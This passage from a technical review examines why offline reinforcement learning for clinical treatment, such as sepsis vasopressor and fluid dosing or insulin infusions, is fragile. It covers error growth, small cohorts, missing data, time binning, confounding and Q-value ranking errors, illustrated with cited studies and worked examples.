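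The construction makes errors grow as they pass backwards through the sequence. Let m = d/2. Each step has m ordinary states that appear in the data and one special state that does not. The special state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features divided by √m, so a linear model has to predict its value by adding their m values and dividing by √m. One of the two available actions leads from every ordinary state to the next step's special state, so the m predictions share the same error. Adding m copies of that error and dividing by √m multiplies it by √m, and the same multiplication happens at each earlier step.

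With ten features, m is 5 and the error grows 2.24-fold per step, or 3,125-fold over ten steps. Halving a random error takes four times as much data, so, ignoring constant factors, offsetting this growth takes about 3,125², or 9.8 million, samples. Three steps would take on the order of 125 samples, and the 18 steps of a full sepsis record would take nearly four trillion.

This is a worst case, and real patients may be much easier to learn from. Wang and colleagues give two conditions that avoid the explosion:

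- **The policy stays close to the data.** They measure the mismatch at each step with a number C, which is at least 1, and their error bound contains the product of these numbers over all steps. If C is 1.1 at each of 18 steps, the product is about 5.6. If C is 2, it is 262,144. A policy that differs slightly from the clinicians' is thus far easier to evaluate than one that departs from it at every step.
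- **The model can represent every update.** It must be able to fit the true Q-values and also the targets that arise from any wrong Q-values it might produce along the way. The data requirement then grows only polynomially with the number of steps. A table meets this condition automatically, but it needs data for every pair of state and treatment. For a neural network trained on patient records, there is no practical way to confirm the condition.

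Collecting new outcomes under the current policy would also avoid the explosion, but offline learning rules that out.

### A task where ten examples were enough

In factory scheduling, a small dataset can work nearly as well as a large one under favourable conditions. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025), a conservative offline algorithm learns which machine should perform which operation next, so that all jobs finish as early as possible. When trained on five small scheduling problems, it produced schedules 11.8% longer than the best known ones. With ten problems, they were 10.5% longer, and training on up to 500 brought little further improvement.

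The ten problems contain much more data than ten patients would. Each came with 100 complete schedules of about 50 steps, for roughly 50,000 transitions in all. Every transition has an exact reward, the increase in total completion time. The outcomes are deterministic, so a single example shows what a choice does in a given state. In the hospital example, by contrast, 50 uses of a dose still left an error of five percentage points.

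Schedules made by random choices were the best training data. They contained 7.7 times as many distinct state-action pairs as schedules from standard dispatching rules. Across the datasets, this coverage was strongly correlated with the algorithm's results, while the average quality of the schedules was not. Doctors cannot choose treatments at random to improve coverage.

Van Remmerden and colleagues then removed the favourable conditions one at a time. For the random data, the gap rose from 11.6% in the standard setting to 39.1% when each schedule had a 10% chance of stopping early at every step, and to 20.5% when every delay counted the same regardless of its length. Giving the whole reward at the end raised the gap only to 13.7%, so a delayed reward did little harm when the outcomes were deterministic. Hospital records have several of these disadvantages at once. Patients die or leave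 at different times, a SOFA-based reward is only a substitute for survival, and the same treatment can have different results in similar patients.

An earlier study by the same team, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Learning to Dispatch for Job Shop Scheduling* (van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2024), suggests that imitation is not always safer with little data. It used 100 solutions from an optimisation program. On problems with ten jobs and ten machines, conservative Q-learning produced schedules 20.6% longer than the program's, compared with 25.3% for a method that learned through simulated trial and error and 33.2% for behaviour cloning.

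Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer May Be Better*, found that training on a selected part of a large robot dataset could work better than training on all of it. Their method needs the large dataset to make the selection, so the result doesn't show that a small initial collection is enough. The method also tends to select trajectories with high total rewards. If survival were the only reward, it would discard many of the trajectories that end in death, which are already the scarcest part of a clinical dataset.

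### Small clinical cohorts

Bozcuk, Sert and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Treatment Decisions for Advanced Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, trained a DQN on 318 patients from 14 centres, after excluding 163 others for missing data or short follow-up. All had tumours with a mutation that certain drugs target. The network chose among four options, which were older or newer drugs given as either the first treatment or a later one. Only 15 patients had received the rarest option. The network had two layers of 64 units, or about 5,000 weights if it had ten inputs.

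The aim was to keep the cancer from progressing for at least a year, and 122 patients achieved this. Bozcuk and colleagues added 74 synthetic patients to this group to match the 196 whose cancer progressed, and trained on 90% of the enlarged dataset. They compared the DQN with an ensemble of decision trees using the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above one without it. The DQN's AUC was 0.80 and the trees' was 0.73. However, the trees had a higher F1 score (0.65 compared with 0.60), which balances missed cases against false alarms.

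The remaining 10% is only 39 cases. If the AUC came from those, its standard error would be about 0.07, as large as the DQN's advantage. The synthetic patients could also make the test too easy. The method creates them by interpolating between real patients, so splitting the data afterwards can put closely related records in both the training and test sets. Bozcuk and colleagues also adjusted the rewards by hand to favour newer drugs, so the network's preference for those drugs is weak evidence that they work better. They released the system as a public web application for experimental use, acknowledged that thousands of patients would be preferable, and planned a prospective study.

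A dataset with thousands of patients can still be small if there are many treatments to choose from. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Dynamic Treatment Regimes from Medical Registry Data through Deep Q-network*, used data from 6,021 bone marrow transplant patients to study graft-versus-host disease, in which donor immune cells attack the patient's body. Clinicians had used 283 drug combinations for the acute form, so even if every patient had needed treatment, there would be only about 21 patients per combination at each decision. Liu and colleagues first trained a network to predict the clinicians' choices, then limited the deep Q-network to the most likely ones.

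Liu and colleagues kept 20% of the patients for testing and calculated the average reward of those who had received the recommended treatment. For acute disease, it was 0.717 for the DQN's recommendations (95% confidence interval 0.683 to 0.729) and 0.673 for the clinicians' choices (0.663 to 0.694). Giving everyone the most common treatment scored 0.693. They attribute the overlap between the intervals to the limited sample. Few test patients had received the DQN's first choice, so Liu and colleagues also used a second network to predict the rewards of untried treatments, but its predictions are limited by the same shortage of data.

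Some teams generate extra patients. Liu and colleagues describe a lung cancer study with 114 training patients and 38 test patients, in which the DQN learned radiation doses from virtual patients produced by other neural networks. Virtual patients can make training smoother, but they add no observations of how real patients respond. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Domain Adaptation for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Samples*, analysed how much weight such data should get. Their combined loss is:

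(1 − λ) · (loss on real data) + λ · (loss on simulated data)

The best weight λ is usually between 0 and 1. It should be higher when real samples are few and lower when the simulator differs more from reality. With 114 patients, however, that difference is hard to measure, so the best λ is also uncertain.

Li, Liu and Kang (2026), in *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, studied a simpler decision: how intensively to give herbal medicine to patients with inflammatory bowel disease in remission. Of their 1,181 patients, 431 relapsed within a year. The data contained 4,141 transitions, or about 3.5 per patient, and they deliberately used few variables so that the assumptions could be inspected. The policy recommended more intensive treatment as a stool marker of inflammation rose. A model based on decision trees estimated the policy's average reward at 0.552, compared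 with 0.063 for the clinicians. Actual outcomes differed less. Patients were in remission at the next visit in 70.0% of cases where the treatment matched the policy and 59.6% where it did not, and even this gap may reflect differences between the patients rather than the treatment.

### Simpler models

Q-learning does not require a neural network. In fitted Q-iteration, the algorithm computes a target for every recorded transition, fits a regression model to the targets, and repeats the process with the new predictions. The model can be a table, a linear formula or an ensemble of decision trees.

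A table is easy to inspect but takes a lot of data to fill. The AI Clinician's table has 18,750 entries (750 states by 25 treatments), so the 5,000 transitions in the hospital example would leave at least 73% of them empty. Lee and colleagues used 60 states and two treatments for diuretics. A table of that size has only 120 entries, and the same data would average about 42 transitions per entry, but it groups patients more coarsely.

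A linear model with 47 variables and 25 doses has 1,200 weights, far fewer than the network's 26,000 but still 16 for each of the 75 deaths. A common rule for medical prediction models is to have at least ten outcome events per variable. Li and colleagues had 13.9, with 431 relapses and 31 variables. By that rule, 75 deaths are enough for only seven variables, and the rule is for predicting one outcome, not comparing 25 doses. A linear model can also diverge, as the single-weight example in the previous section showed.

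Tree ensembles that average their training targets, such as random forests, are more stable. If all Q-values start at zero and the only rewards are ±100 at the end, every target is either a final reward or 0.99 times an earlier prediction, so the averages stay between −100 and 100. Boosted trees can overshoot this range because they add up corrections.

Studies of outcome prediction give some indirect evidence for simpler models. Li and colleagues compared seven ways to predict relapse, including a neural network, random forests and boosted trees. Logistic regression performed best overall, with an AUC of 0.783 in the original cohort and 0.710 (95% confidence interval 0.600 to 0.820) in 96 patients from another hospital. But among the 15 standard models in Bozcuk and colleagues' lung cancer study, a tree ensemble reached 0.73 and logistic regression only 0.63. Neither comparison tested which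 model gives the best treatment policy.

A simpler model also doesn't remove confounding or the bias from taking the maximum of noisy value estimates. A tree can still group five patients who survived by chance in one leaf and recommend their dose for all similar patients. Requiring at least 50 patients in each leaf would make this less likely, but a tree fitted to 500 patients could then distinguish at most ten combinations of patient type and dose at any one step.

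## What do missing values and irregular timing do to the learned policy?

Hospitals do not measure every variable on a fixed schedule. Laboratories measure lactate, for example, only when a doctor orders it. Researchers therefore divide each record into equal time steps and fill the gaps before training. Both operations can change which dose the network selects, and a larger dataset prepared in the same way has the same problem.

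### Why values are missing

Fleming, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2019), in *Missingness as Stability*, describe two ways gaps arise. Some come from dividing the record into time steps. If a patient has a blood test once a day, five of every six four-hour steps have no result. Others come from doctors' judgement. Intensive care doctors often order an erythrocyte sedimentation rate when they suspect inflammation or infection, so a chart without one suggests they suspected neither. Since doctors test sick patients more often, gaps tend to indicate better health.

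The link between testing and illness is strong. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Those with life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients. Fleming and colleagues cite an analysis of 272 common tests in which the presence of a result, whatever its value, was associated with survival for 86% of the tests. Staff collect routine samples in the early morning, so an order at another time suggests concern. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time of an order sometimes predicts death better than the result does. The same review describes a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients that came at least partly from more intensive sampling of the sicker patients, though researchers first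 attributed it to the body clock.

Statisticians call missing data ignorable if the recorded information fully explains which values are missing, as when a hospital measures lactate whenever the recorded blood pressure falls below a limit. The gaps are nonignorable if they also depend on something unrecorded, such as the missing value itself. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that when records stop early, standard estimates of a policy's value remain unbiased if the gaps are ignorable but can be biased if they are not. Researchers cannot tell from the data alone which case applies, so they have to judge it from what they know about the hospital.

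Death can create nonignorable gaps when the reward depends on SOFA. Suppose 100 patients in the same state receive the same dose. The score falls by one point in 80 of them and would rise by four points in the other 20, but ten of those 20 die before anyone can score them again. The true average change is zero, but the 90 recorded changes average −0.44, so the dose appears to help.

Wang and colleagues correct this with inverse probability weighting, which weights each recorded patient by one divided by their probability of remaining in the record. The ten deteriorating patients who survived had a 50% chance of remaining, so each counts twice, and the average returns to zero. But researchers have to estimate that probability, and for nonignorable gaps they need an auxiliary variable to do so. A reward based only on survival avoids this problem because the record includes deaths.

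### What filling the gaps does to the state

The most common way to fill in a missing value is to carry the last measurement forward. Fleming and colleagues found that few reinforcement learning studies that did this also gave the algorithm an indicator of which values were measured. Without one, the algorithm can't distinguish a lactate of 4.0 measured five minutes ago from one measured twelve hours ago.

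Carrying values forward also moves rewards to the wrong step. Suppose a patient's lactate is 4.0 at step 1 and is next measured at step 4, when it is 1.5, and that the true level fell evenly in between. The SOFA and lactate reward of Raghu and colleagues includes the term −2 × tanh(change in lactate). With the true values, this term adds about 1.36 points to each of the three transitions. With the carried values, it adds nothing to the first two and 1.97 to the third. The treatment in the third transition therefore gets all the credit for a recovery that began eight hours earlier. The total also falls from 4.09 to 1.97 because tanh flattens large changes.

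A gentler method lets an old value fade towards an average:

filled value = ξ × (last value) + (1 − ξ) × (average value)

The weight ξ on the last measurement is between 0 and 1, and the network learns how quickly it should fall as time passes. If the last lactate was 4.0, the average is 2.0 and ξ has fallen to 0.5, the filled value is 3.0. However, the average comes only from patients who had a lactate test, and they tend to be sicker than the rest. The filled value can therefore be too high for a stable patient who was not tested.

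*Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2026) used this method and added inputs describing the pattern of testing, including the time since each measurement, the number of measurements so far and how often staff had written notes. In retrospective estimates on sepsis records from MIMIC-III, with a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death, the policy's value rose from 0.507 to 0.679, compared with 0.528 for the clinicians' policy. Without text, the estimate was only 0.574, so much of the gain depends on the notes.

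The simplest remedy for missing values is to add an input for each variable that is 1 if its value is missing and 0 otherwise. Fleming and colleagues tested this on 8,983 intensive-care patients at Stanford who were receiving heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Doctors adjust the dose using a clotting time called aPTT. The median change in aPTT between the preceding and following measurements was 27 seconds when a related clotting test was missing and 35 seconds when it was present, so missing tests marked more stable periods. Adding these inputs improved the policy's estimated reward under all four estimation methods, but the estimates were too noisy for the improvement to be significant.

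Inputs that record whether and when a test was done make the policy dependent on the testing habits of the hospital that supplied the data. If another hospital measures lactate every six hours in everyone, a recent result there doesn't mean that a doctor was worried, but a network trained on the first hospital's records would treat it as if it did.

### How an incomplete state makes a drug look harmful

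Filled values break the Markov assumption, because the state no longer contains everything that matters from the past. Two patients may both have a recorded lactate of 4.0, one measured just now and the other carried forward from twelve hours ago. The earlier record would help predict how their futures differ, but the algorithm treats them as the same case. Several studies that Lu and colleagues criticised left past doses out of the state, which has a similar effect.

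A recurrent network, which updates a running summary as it processes the record in order, can restore some of the lost history. Liang and colleagues also update a hidden estimate of the patient's condition after each treatment. They prove that without this update, early decisions in their model would receive no training signal from a reward that arrives only at the end.

No summary of the record can recover what nobody wrote down. Suppose 200 patients have identical recorded states. Half are much sicker than the other half, which the doctors can tell from cold, mottled skin and confusion that they don't enter in the chart. They give most of the sicker patients a high vasopressor dose. In this invented case, the high dose helps both groups:

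| Patients | Dose | Number | Survivors | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sick | low | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Less sick | high | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Sicker | low | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Sicker | high | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| All | low | 100 | 82 | 82% |
| All | high | 100 | 67 | 67% |

The network receives only the last two rows. With rewards of ±100 at the end of this step, it learns a Q-value of 64 for the low dose and 34 for the high dose, so it recommends the low dose to everyone. If all 200 patients received the low dose, 70% would survive, compared with 74.5% under the doctors' own choices and 77.5% if everyone received the high dose. The learned policy is therefore worse than the doctors' choices it was trained on, although its Q-value of 64 corresponds to 82% survival. Training on two million such patients would produce the same two Q-values with smaller standard errors.

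In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found signs of this bias in 21,189 intensive-care stays. When they grouped similar time points into states in the usual way, patients with and without septic shock often fell into the same state. Within such a state, those in shock received much higher median vasopressor doses, evidently because doctors were using information that the state did not contain. The team then gave more weight to the variables most closely related to treatment and outcome before forming 200 states, and the doses within each state became more alike.

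This is a useful check, because a state is incomplete if another recorded variable still separates patients whom doctors treat differently. But it can't detect an influence that wasn't recorded. Even after the correction, giving everyone no vasopressors and the least fluid had an estimated value not significantly different from that of the clinicians' policy. Both values were higher than that of random treatment. Almost no treatment is unlikely to be as good as ordinary care for patients in septic shock, so some confounding probably remained.

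### When the state contains the future

Even if no value is missing, cutting records into equal time steps, called binning, can also put measurements taken after a treatment decision into the state paired with that decision. For example, the state for the step from 08:00 to 12:00 might include the average blood pressure over those four hours, and the action is the dose given in the same period. If the clinician chose that dose at 08:15, the average includes readings that were not yet available.

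Here are three steps from an invented record:

| Step | Average arterial pressure (mmHg) | Vasopressor level |
|---|---|---|
| 04:00–08:00 | 58 | 0 |
| 08:00–12:00 | 70 | 3 |
| 12:00–16:00 | 74 | 2 |

The doctor started the vasopressor soon after 08:00 because the patient's blood pressure was low, and the drug raised it. If the state and the action come from the same row, the record seems to show a doctor choosing level 3 for a patient whose pressure was already 70, above the usual target of 65. The algorithm then treats an effect of the dose as a reason for choosing it. In a hospital, a program choosing a dose at 08:00 would have only the reading of 58, which the record pairs with no drug.

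Shengpu Tang and colleagues examined this error in *Off by a beat*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in May 2026. According to Emory University, where Tang works, they found it in 80% of the papers they checked on reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment, including Tang's own work from 2020. Policies with the error recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. In simulations based on clinical data, such a policy left mortality unchanged, while a policy trained without the error reduced it by 8–10%. It is unclear from Emory's account whether this reduction is relative or in percentage points, and the effect in a real hospital could differ.

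Retrospective testing doesn't reveal the mistake if the test records have the same misalignment. As in the training data, the state in each test step then already reflects the effect of the dose paired with it, so the policy seems to predict how patients will respond.

Shifting the action index back by one step fixes this by pairing each state with the treatment of the following step. In the example, the pressure of 58 is paired with level 3, and 70 with level 2. Each decision then uses only information from before the step in which it took effect.

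### How binning can reverse cause and effect

The shift works well if doctors look at the whole previous step before deciding, but they often react within minutes. Suppose a patient on an insulin infusion has a glucose level of 8 mmol/L at 06:00 and 14 at 09:00. A nurse increases the insulin at 09:14, and by 11:30 the level is down to 9. With four-hour steps, the average is 8 in the first step and 11.5 in the second. The shift pairs the insulin increase with the first step, so glucose appears to rise from 8 to 11.5 after the increase, because the reading of 14 that prompted it is now counted as part of its result.

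*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) measured how often binning reverses the order of a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it. Among 12,238 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV who had received insulin infusions, the study found 39,342 high readings followed by an increase in insulin, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 low readings followed by a reduction, with a median delay of 8 minutes. Binning reversed more than 70% of these pairs, even though the team had applied the shift.

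Even one-hour steps reversed a large share, and wider steps reversed more. A rough calculation shows why: if doctors always respond 14 minutes after a reading, and readings are spread evenly over time, the reading and the response fall in the same one-hour step 77% of the time and in the same four-hour step 94% of the time. To avoid most reversals, the steps would have to be shorter than the doctors' reaction time.

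Averaging also hides dangerous events. A glucose level of 3 mmol/L is low enough to need immediate treatment, but averaged with a reading of 9 it becomes a normal 6. Several changes to the infusion within one step merge into a single average dose, which the patient may never have received. Frost and colleagues did not measure vasopressors, but four-hour steps are likely to reverse many of those decisions as well, because staff adjust these drugs to blood pressure readings that change from minute to minute.

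### A trial on virtual patients

To test whether these distortions harm a policy, Frost and colleagues used the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for some animal studies. The 30 virtual patients were ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. They used 18 patients for training, six for tuning and six for the final test. The time between insulin decisions varied at random from ten minutes to two hours.

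A program trained by trial and error in the simulator acted as the clinician. The team chose an intermediate version, at roughly 70–80% of the program's best performance, to leave room for improvement. This version generated 10 million transitions, so the experiment tested the effect of timing with abundant data.

Frost and colleagues prepared these data in four ways. One version kept the original timing. Another treated every ten minutes as a new decision, even if the dose had continued unchanged, and the other two used two-hour and four-hour steps. They trained behaviour cloning and two offline algorithms, implicit Q-learning (IQL) and conservative Q-learning (CQL), on each version. They repeated each training run with 50 random seeds and then used the policies to treat the virtual test patients.

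With the original timing, IQL and CQL clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. Every algorithm trained on four-hour steps did worse than the clinician, with scores up to 60% lower than with the original timing. Two-hour steps gave results in between. Of the policies trained on altered timing, only IQL with ten-minute decisions outperformed the clinician, and only modestly. A simple navigation game gave very similar results.

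The ten-minute version contains no averages or reversed pairs, so they can't explain its weakness. A policy trained on it learns to choose doses that can be corrected ten minutes later. If the next decision comes after two hours, a strong dose that would have lasted ten minutes lasts two hours. These policies also did worse than expected when they could act every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate, because a two-hour infusion becomes twelve separate decisions, each of which can lead to an unfamiliar state.

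They also checked whether a hospital could have detected the problem through retrospective evaluation. Fitted Q-evaluation, which trains another network to predict a fixed policy's total reward from the records, was reasonably accurate for IQL and CQL with the original timing and with ten-minute decisions. For policies trained on two-hour or four-hour steps, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. The evaluation used the same binned records as the training, so its predictions were based on the same false sequences of cause and effect.

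The harm may be larger or smaller in real patients. The simulated clinician's decision times were random, whereas a real doctor comes back sooner when a patient deteriorates. The simulator also provides only a few variables, so averaging may remove a larger share of the useful information than it would from a full hospital record. Frost and colleagues did not test algorithms that learn a model of the patient and then plan with it. Still, 43 of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed from 2016 to 2026 used data resampled to regular intervals, and only one explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

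### Are shorter steps enough?

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared time steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. They paired each state with the treatment of the following step to avoid the misalignment described above. To compare policies fairly, they converted the doses and tested each policy on records with all four step lengths.

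Sun and Tang used batch-constrained Q-learning, which rules out treatments that clinicians would rarely choose in a given state. The algorithm therefore needs an estimate of the clinicians' policy. In one setup, they estimated this policy beforehand from similar patients and kept it fixed. In the other, a neural network learned it during training.

With the fixed estimate, time steps of one and two hours gave the best and most stable results overall. On a scale where 100 means that every patient survives, the clinicians scored 94.1. On one-hour test records, the estimated scores were 96.3 for the two-hour policy, 95.8 for the one-hour policy and 93.3 for the eight-hour policy. On four-hour records, all four policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9. In the second setup, the eight-hour policy scored higher than the two-hour policy on one-hour records (96.4 versus 93.8), but the eight-hour estimate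 was very imprecise.

These differences are small compared with their uncertainty. In the first setup, the 95% confidence interval runs from 94.1 to 98.0 for the two-hour policy and from 91.6 to 96.4 for the eight-hour policy. Although the test set contained roughly 2,750 stays, the effective sample size on one-hour records was only about 50, so the estimate was about as precise as one from 50 equally weighted patients. On eight-hour records, the effective sample size was above 300. Shorter steps give the policy more chances to differ from the clinicians, and each difference leaves fewer patients whose treatment resembles the policy's choices.

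Sun and Tang also used a discount factor of 0.99 per step during training. A survival reward 80 hours away therefore keeps about 45% of its value with one-hour steps and 82% with four-hour steps, so the policies differ in the weight given to future rewards as well as in the time resolution of the patient data. Their scores are also retrospective estimates from binned records, and estimates of this kind were too optimistic in the insulin simulator. The study gives a good reason to question the four-hour convention but only weak evidence for any particular replacement.

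### Keeping the original timing

The alternative used by Frost and colleagues drops equal steps altogether. In a semi-Markov decision process, the time between decisions can vary, and the algorithm takes its length into account. The target for a Q-value becomes:

y = r + γ^Δt · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

Here Δt is the time until the next decision, and r is the discounted sum of all rewards during that time. Suppose γ is 0.99 per ten minutes, there is no reward in between, and the best Q-value at the next decision is 60. If that decision comes after ten minutes, the target is 59.4. If it comes after two hours, Δt is 12 ten-minute steps and the target is 60 × 0.99¹², or about 53.2. An ordinary DQN would use 59.4 in both cases. With a reward for safe glucose levels, r also reflects how long the patient spent at each level, so two hours of low glucose reduce r more than ten minutes would.

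*Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* gives a formal way to make this change in nearly any offline method that learns values. The change does not address missing measurements. When Liang and colleagues added semi-Markov timing to their baseline, its estimated value rose by only 2.2%, compared with 33.9% when they modelled the gaps and the pattern of note-writing. But they used four-hour decision steps, which may have left little natural timing to exploit.

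Few public datasets preserve when doctors made decisions. The standard sepsis datasets, including a recent one based on MIMIC-IV, use four-hour steps, and a synthetic HIV dataset uses one-month steps. *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) provides a dataset of insulin decisions in intensive care with their original timing. It contains 376,310 decisions for 12,209 patients from MIMIC-IV. Each state is a list of up to 400 earlier events with their times and values, so researchers don't have to fill gaps or average readings first.

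A chart records changes to an infusion, but it has no entry when a doctor looks at the patient and decides to leave the dose alone. Binning hides this problem. Frost and Harris address it by counting every glucose reading as a decision point. They look at the insulin rate from five minutes before the reading to at most 30 minutes after it, and label the decision as keeping, changing or stopping the infusion. When they trained IQL and CQL on these data, the ordinary and semi-Markov versions learned different policies from identical inputs. The semi-Markov version of IQL had the highest estimated reward.

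Sepsis would be harder to model this way. A glucose reading is a clear point at which to decide on insulin, but doctors adjust fluids and vasopressors in response to blood pressure, urine output, lactate and the patient's appearance, so researchers would have to choose which of these events count as decision points. Precise timing also doesn't remove confounding. Frost and Harris acknowledge that their records still lack what staff could see at the bedside.

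## How does an error in a predicted value become a wrong treatment recommendation?

A deep Q-network recommends the treatment with the highest Q-value, so its recommendation depends only on how the Q-values rank. Suppose two doses have true values of 70 and 68 for a patient. A network that predicts 50 and 48 is wrong by 20 points on each dose but still recommends the better one. Another that predicts 68.5 and 69.5 is wrong by only 1.5 points on each but recommends the worse one. The mean squared error is 400 for the first network and 2.25 for the second, so a loss based on squared error is lower for the network that ranks the doses wrongly.

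An error in a predicted value can easily lead to a wrong recommendation because Q-values usually differ much more between patients than between doses. The Q-values of a stable patient and a dying one can be more than 100 points apart, while a change of dose may change the Q-value by only two points. A network can therefore remove most of its loss by learning how ill patients are, and still learn little about which dose helps them. A dueling network has a separate part for the differences between treatments, but it trains on the same loss.

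### Two doses with nearly the same value

With rewards of ±100, one percentage point of survival is worth 2 points near the end of the record. Suppose 85% of patients in some state survive on dose A and 84% on dose B, which gives true Q-values of 70 and 68. If each predicted value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between them has an error of √(5² + 5²), or 7.07 points. The probability that dose B ranks first is:

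P(B ranks first) = Φ(−2 / 7.07) ≈ 0.39

Here Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The network would recommend the worse dose 39% of the time.

At 15% mortality, about 200 comparable patients per dose would give an error of 5 points. To bring the 39% down to 5%, the error in each value would have to fall to 0.86 points, or 0.43 percentage points of survival. That takes 0.15 × 0.85 / 0.0043², or roughly 6,900 comparable patients on each dose. The training set in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) had 4,043 patients across all states and all 25 treatments, and 15% of them died.

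Mistakes between nearly equal doses are common, but each one costs little. With the same 5-point errors, the results for different survival gaps are:

| True difference in survival | Chance of recommending the worse dose | Average survival lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 39% | 0.39 points |
| 2 percentage points | 29% | 0.57 points |
| 5 percentage points | 8% | 0.39 points |
| 10 percentage points | 0.2% | 0.02 points |

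The table shows that the network rarely recommends the wrong dose when the difference in survival is large, but this holds only if both doses are common. If dose B is rare and its value has an error of 15 points, the network recommends it 10% of the time even when it lowers survival by ten percentage points. More options also make the ranking less reliable. If one of 25 treatments is 2 points better than all the others, and every value has an error of 5 points, the best treatment ranks first only about 8% of the time, compared with 4% for random choice.

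When treatments have close predicted values, the recommendation can also depend on when training stops. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that a single update to a double DQN trained on Atari games changed the top-ranked action in roughly 10% of states, although each update used only 32 transitions. These changes continued after scores had stopped improving, and also occurred when the training data were fixed, as they are in a hospital database. They were less frequent with an algorithm that widens the gap between the best action's value and the rest. The rate may be different for sepsis networks, but stopping training a few updates later could change the recommended dose for some patients.

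### How an outdated lactate value changes the dose

Errors in the patient data can change the ranking even if the network has learned every Q-value correctly. Suppose a patient's lactate was 1.8 mmol/L ten hours ago and has since risen to 4.2, but nobody has repeated the test. The state still contains 1.8. For patients who are otherwise similar, suppose the Q-values of two vasopressor doses are:

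Q(low dose) = 80 − 8 × lactate

Q(high dose) = 71 − 5 × lactate

At the recorded level of 1.8, the low dose scores 65.6 and the high dose 62.0, so the network recommends the low dose. At the true level of 4.2, the low dose scores 46.4 and the high dose 50.0, so the high dose is better. The outdated value therefore leads the network to recommend a dose that scores 3.6 points lower, a loss of about 1.8 percentage points of survival.

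The two lines cross at a lactate of 3.0, so the recommendation is wrong only when the recorded and true levels are on opposite sides of 3.0. If the recorded level were 4.2 and the true level 6.6, the measurement error would be just as large, but the network would still recommend the right dose. Giving the network the time since each measurement, as Tan and colleagues did for tube feeding, can make it rely less on old results but doesn't provide the current level.

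### What happens after the first wrong dose

The patient in this example receives too little vasopressor. Four hours later, their blood pressure is low, their lactate is high and they are still on the low dose. Clinicians would usually have raised the dose by then, so the records contain few such patients. The network's Q-values for the next decision are therefore less reliable, and another poor choice can make the patient even less like those in the records.

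Suppose a policy has a 5% chance at each step of moving a patient into states that the records do not cover, and that the patient then stays there. Over the 18 steps of a full sepsis record, 60% of patients would leave the covered states, and the average patient would spend about six decisions outside them. Over nine steps, the average would be 1.6 decisions, so doubling the length of treatment almost quadruples the exposure. This calculation overstates the exposure because some patients would return to familiar states, and a doctor could overrule a bad dose.

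The first Q-value assumes that the policy will choose well at every later step, so it is too high if the policy makes these later mistakes. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points out that a policy can work well at first and then lead patients into states for which its model is unreliable. The further a policy departs from the clinicians' choices, the more of its effects remain untested.

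### How design choices and random seeds change sepsis doses

Lu and colleagues measured how much a sepsis policy changes when researchers alter its design. They trained a dueling double DQN on data from MIMIC-III, using 80% of 7,956 patients for training and validation and the rest for testing. Their baseline divided the first 72 hours in intensive care into one-hour steps. A recurrent network called an LSTM summarised each patient's history, including earlier doses. The reward at each step was the improvement in the patient's predicted chance of surviving 30 days.

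They changed one part of this design at a time and trained each version five times from different starting weights. For most comparisons, they kept the run with the highest estimated value. Since nobody knows the correct doses, they compared how often each policy recommended each of the 25 treatments:

| Change to the baseline | Effect on the recommendations |
|---|---|
| Earlier doses left out of the state | 1.6–1.8 times as much vasopressor and 1.7–3.1 times as much fluid |
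| Four-hour steps | Vasopressors 40% more often, fluid alone 34% less often |
| Reward based on survival time and final SOFA score | High fluid doses more often, and more variation between seeds |
| GRU, a similar recurrent network, in place of the LSTM | Fluids more often |
| Another random seed | Different vasopressor doses, but similar estimated value |

When the state omitted earlier doses, the network recommended a vasopressor at every time point. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the harm both drugs can do as they build up, such as fluid collecting in the lungs. Patients who have already had a lot of treatment tend to do worse, and doctors are less likely to give them more. Without past doses in the state, the network associates the poor outcomes with withholding further treatment, and so overestimates the benefit of giving more.

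Medical knowledge could not settle some of the other choices, such as whether to summarise a sequence with an LSTM or a GRU. Both are standard, but four-hour steps led to more high vasopressor doses with one and more high fluid doses with the other.

The baseline policies trained with five different random seeds differed in how often they recommended each vasopressor dose, but their fluid doses varied little. Their estimated values were similar, so having the highest estimate was a weak reason to prefer one policy's doses. The estimates can be imprecise, so similar values do not prove that the policies are equally good.

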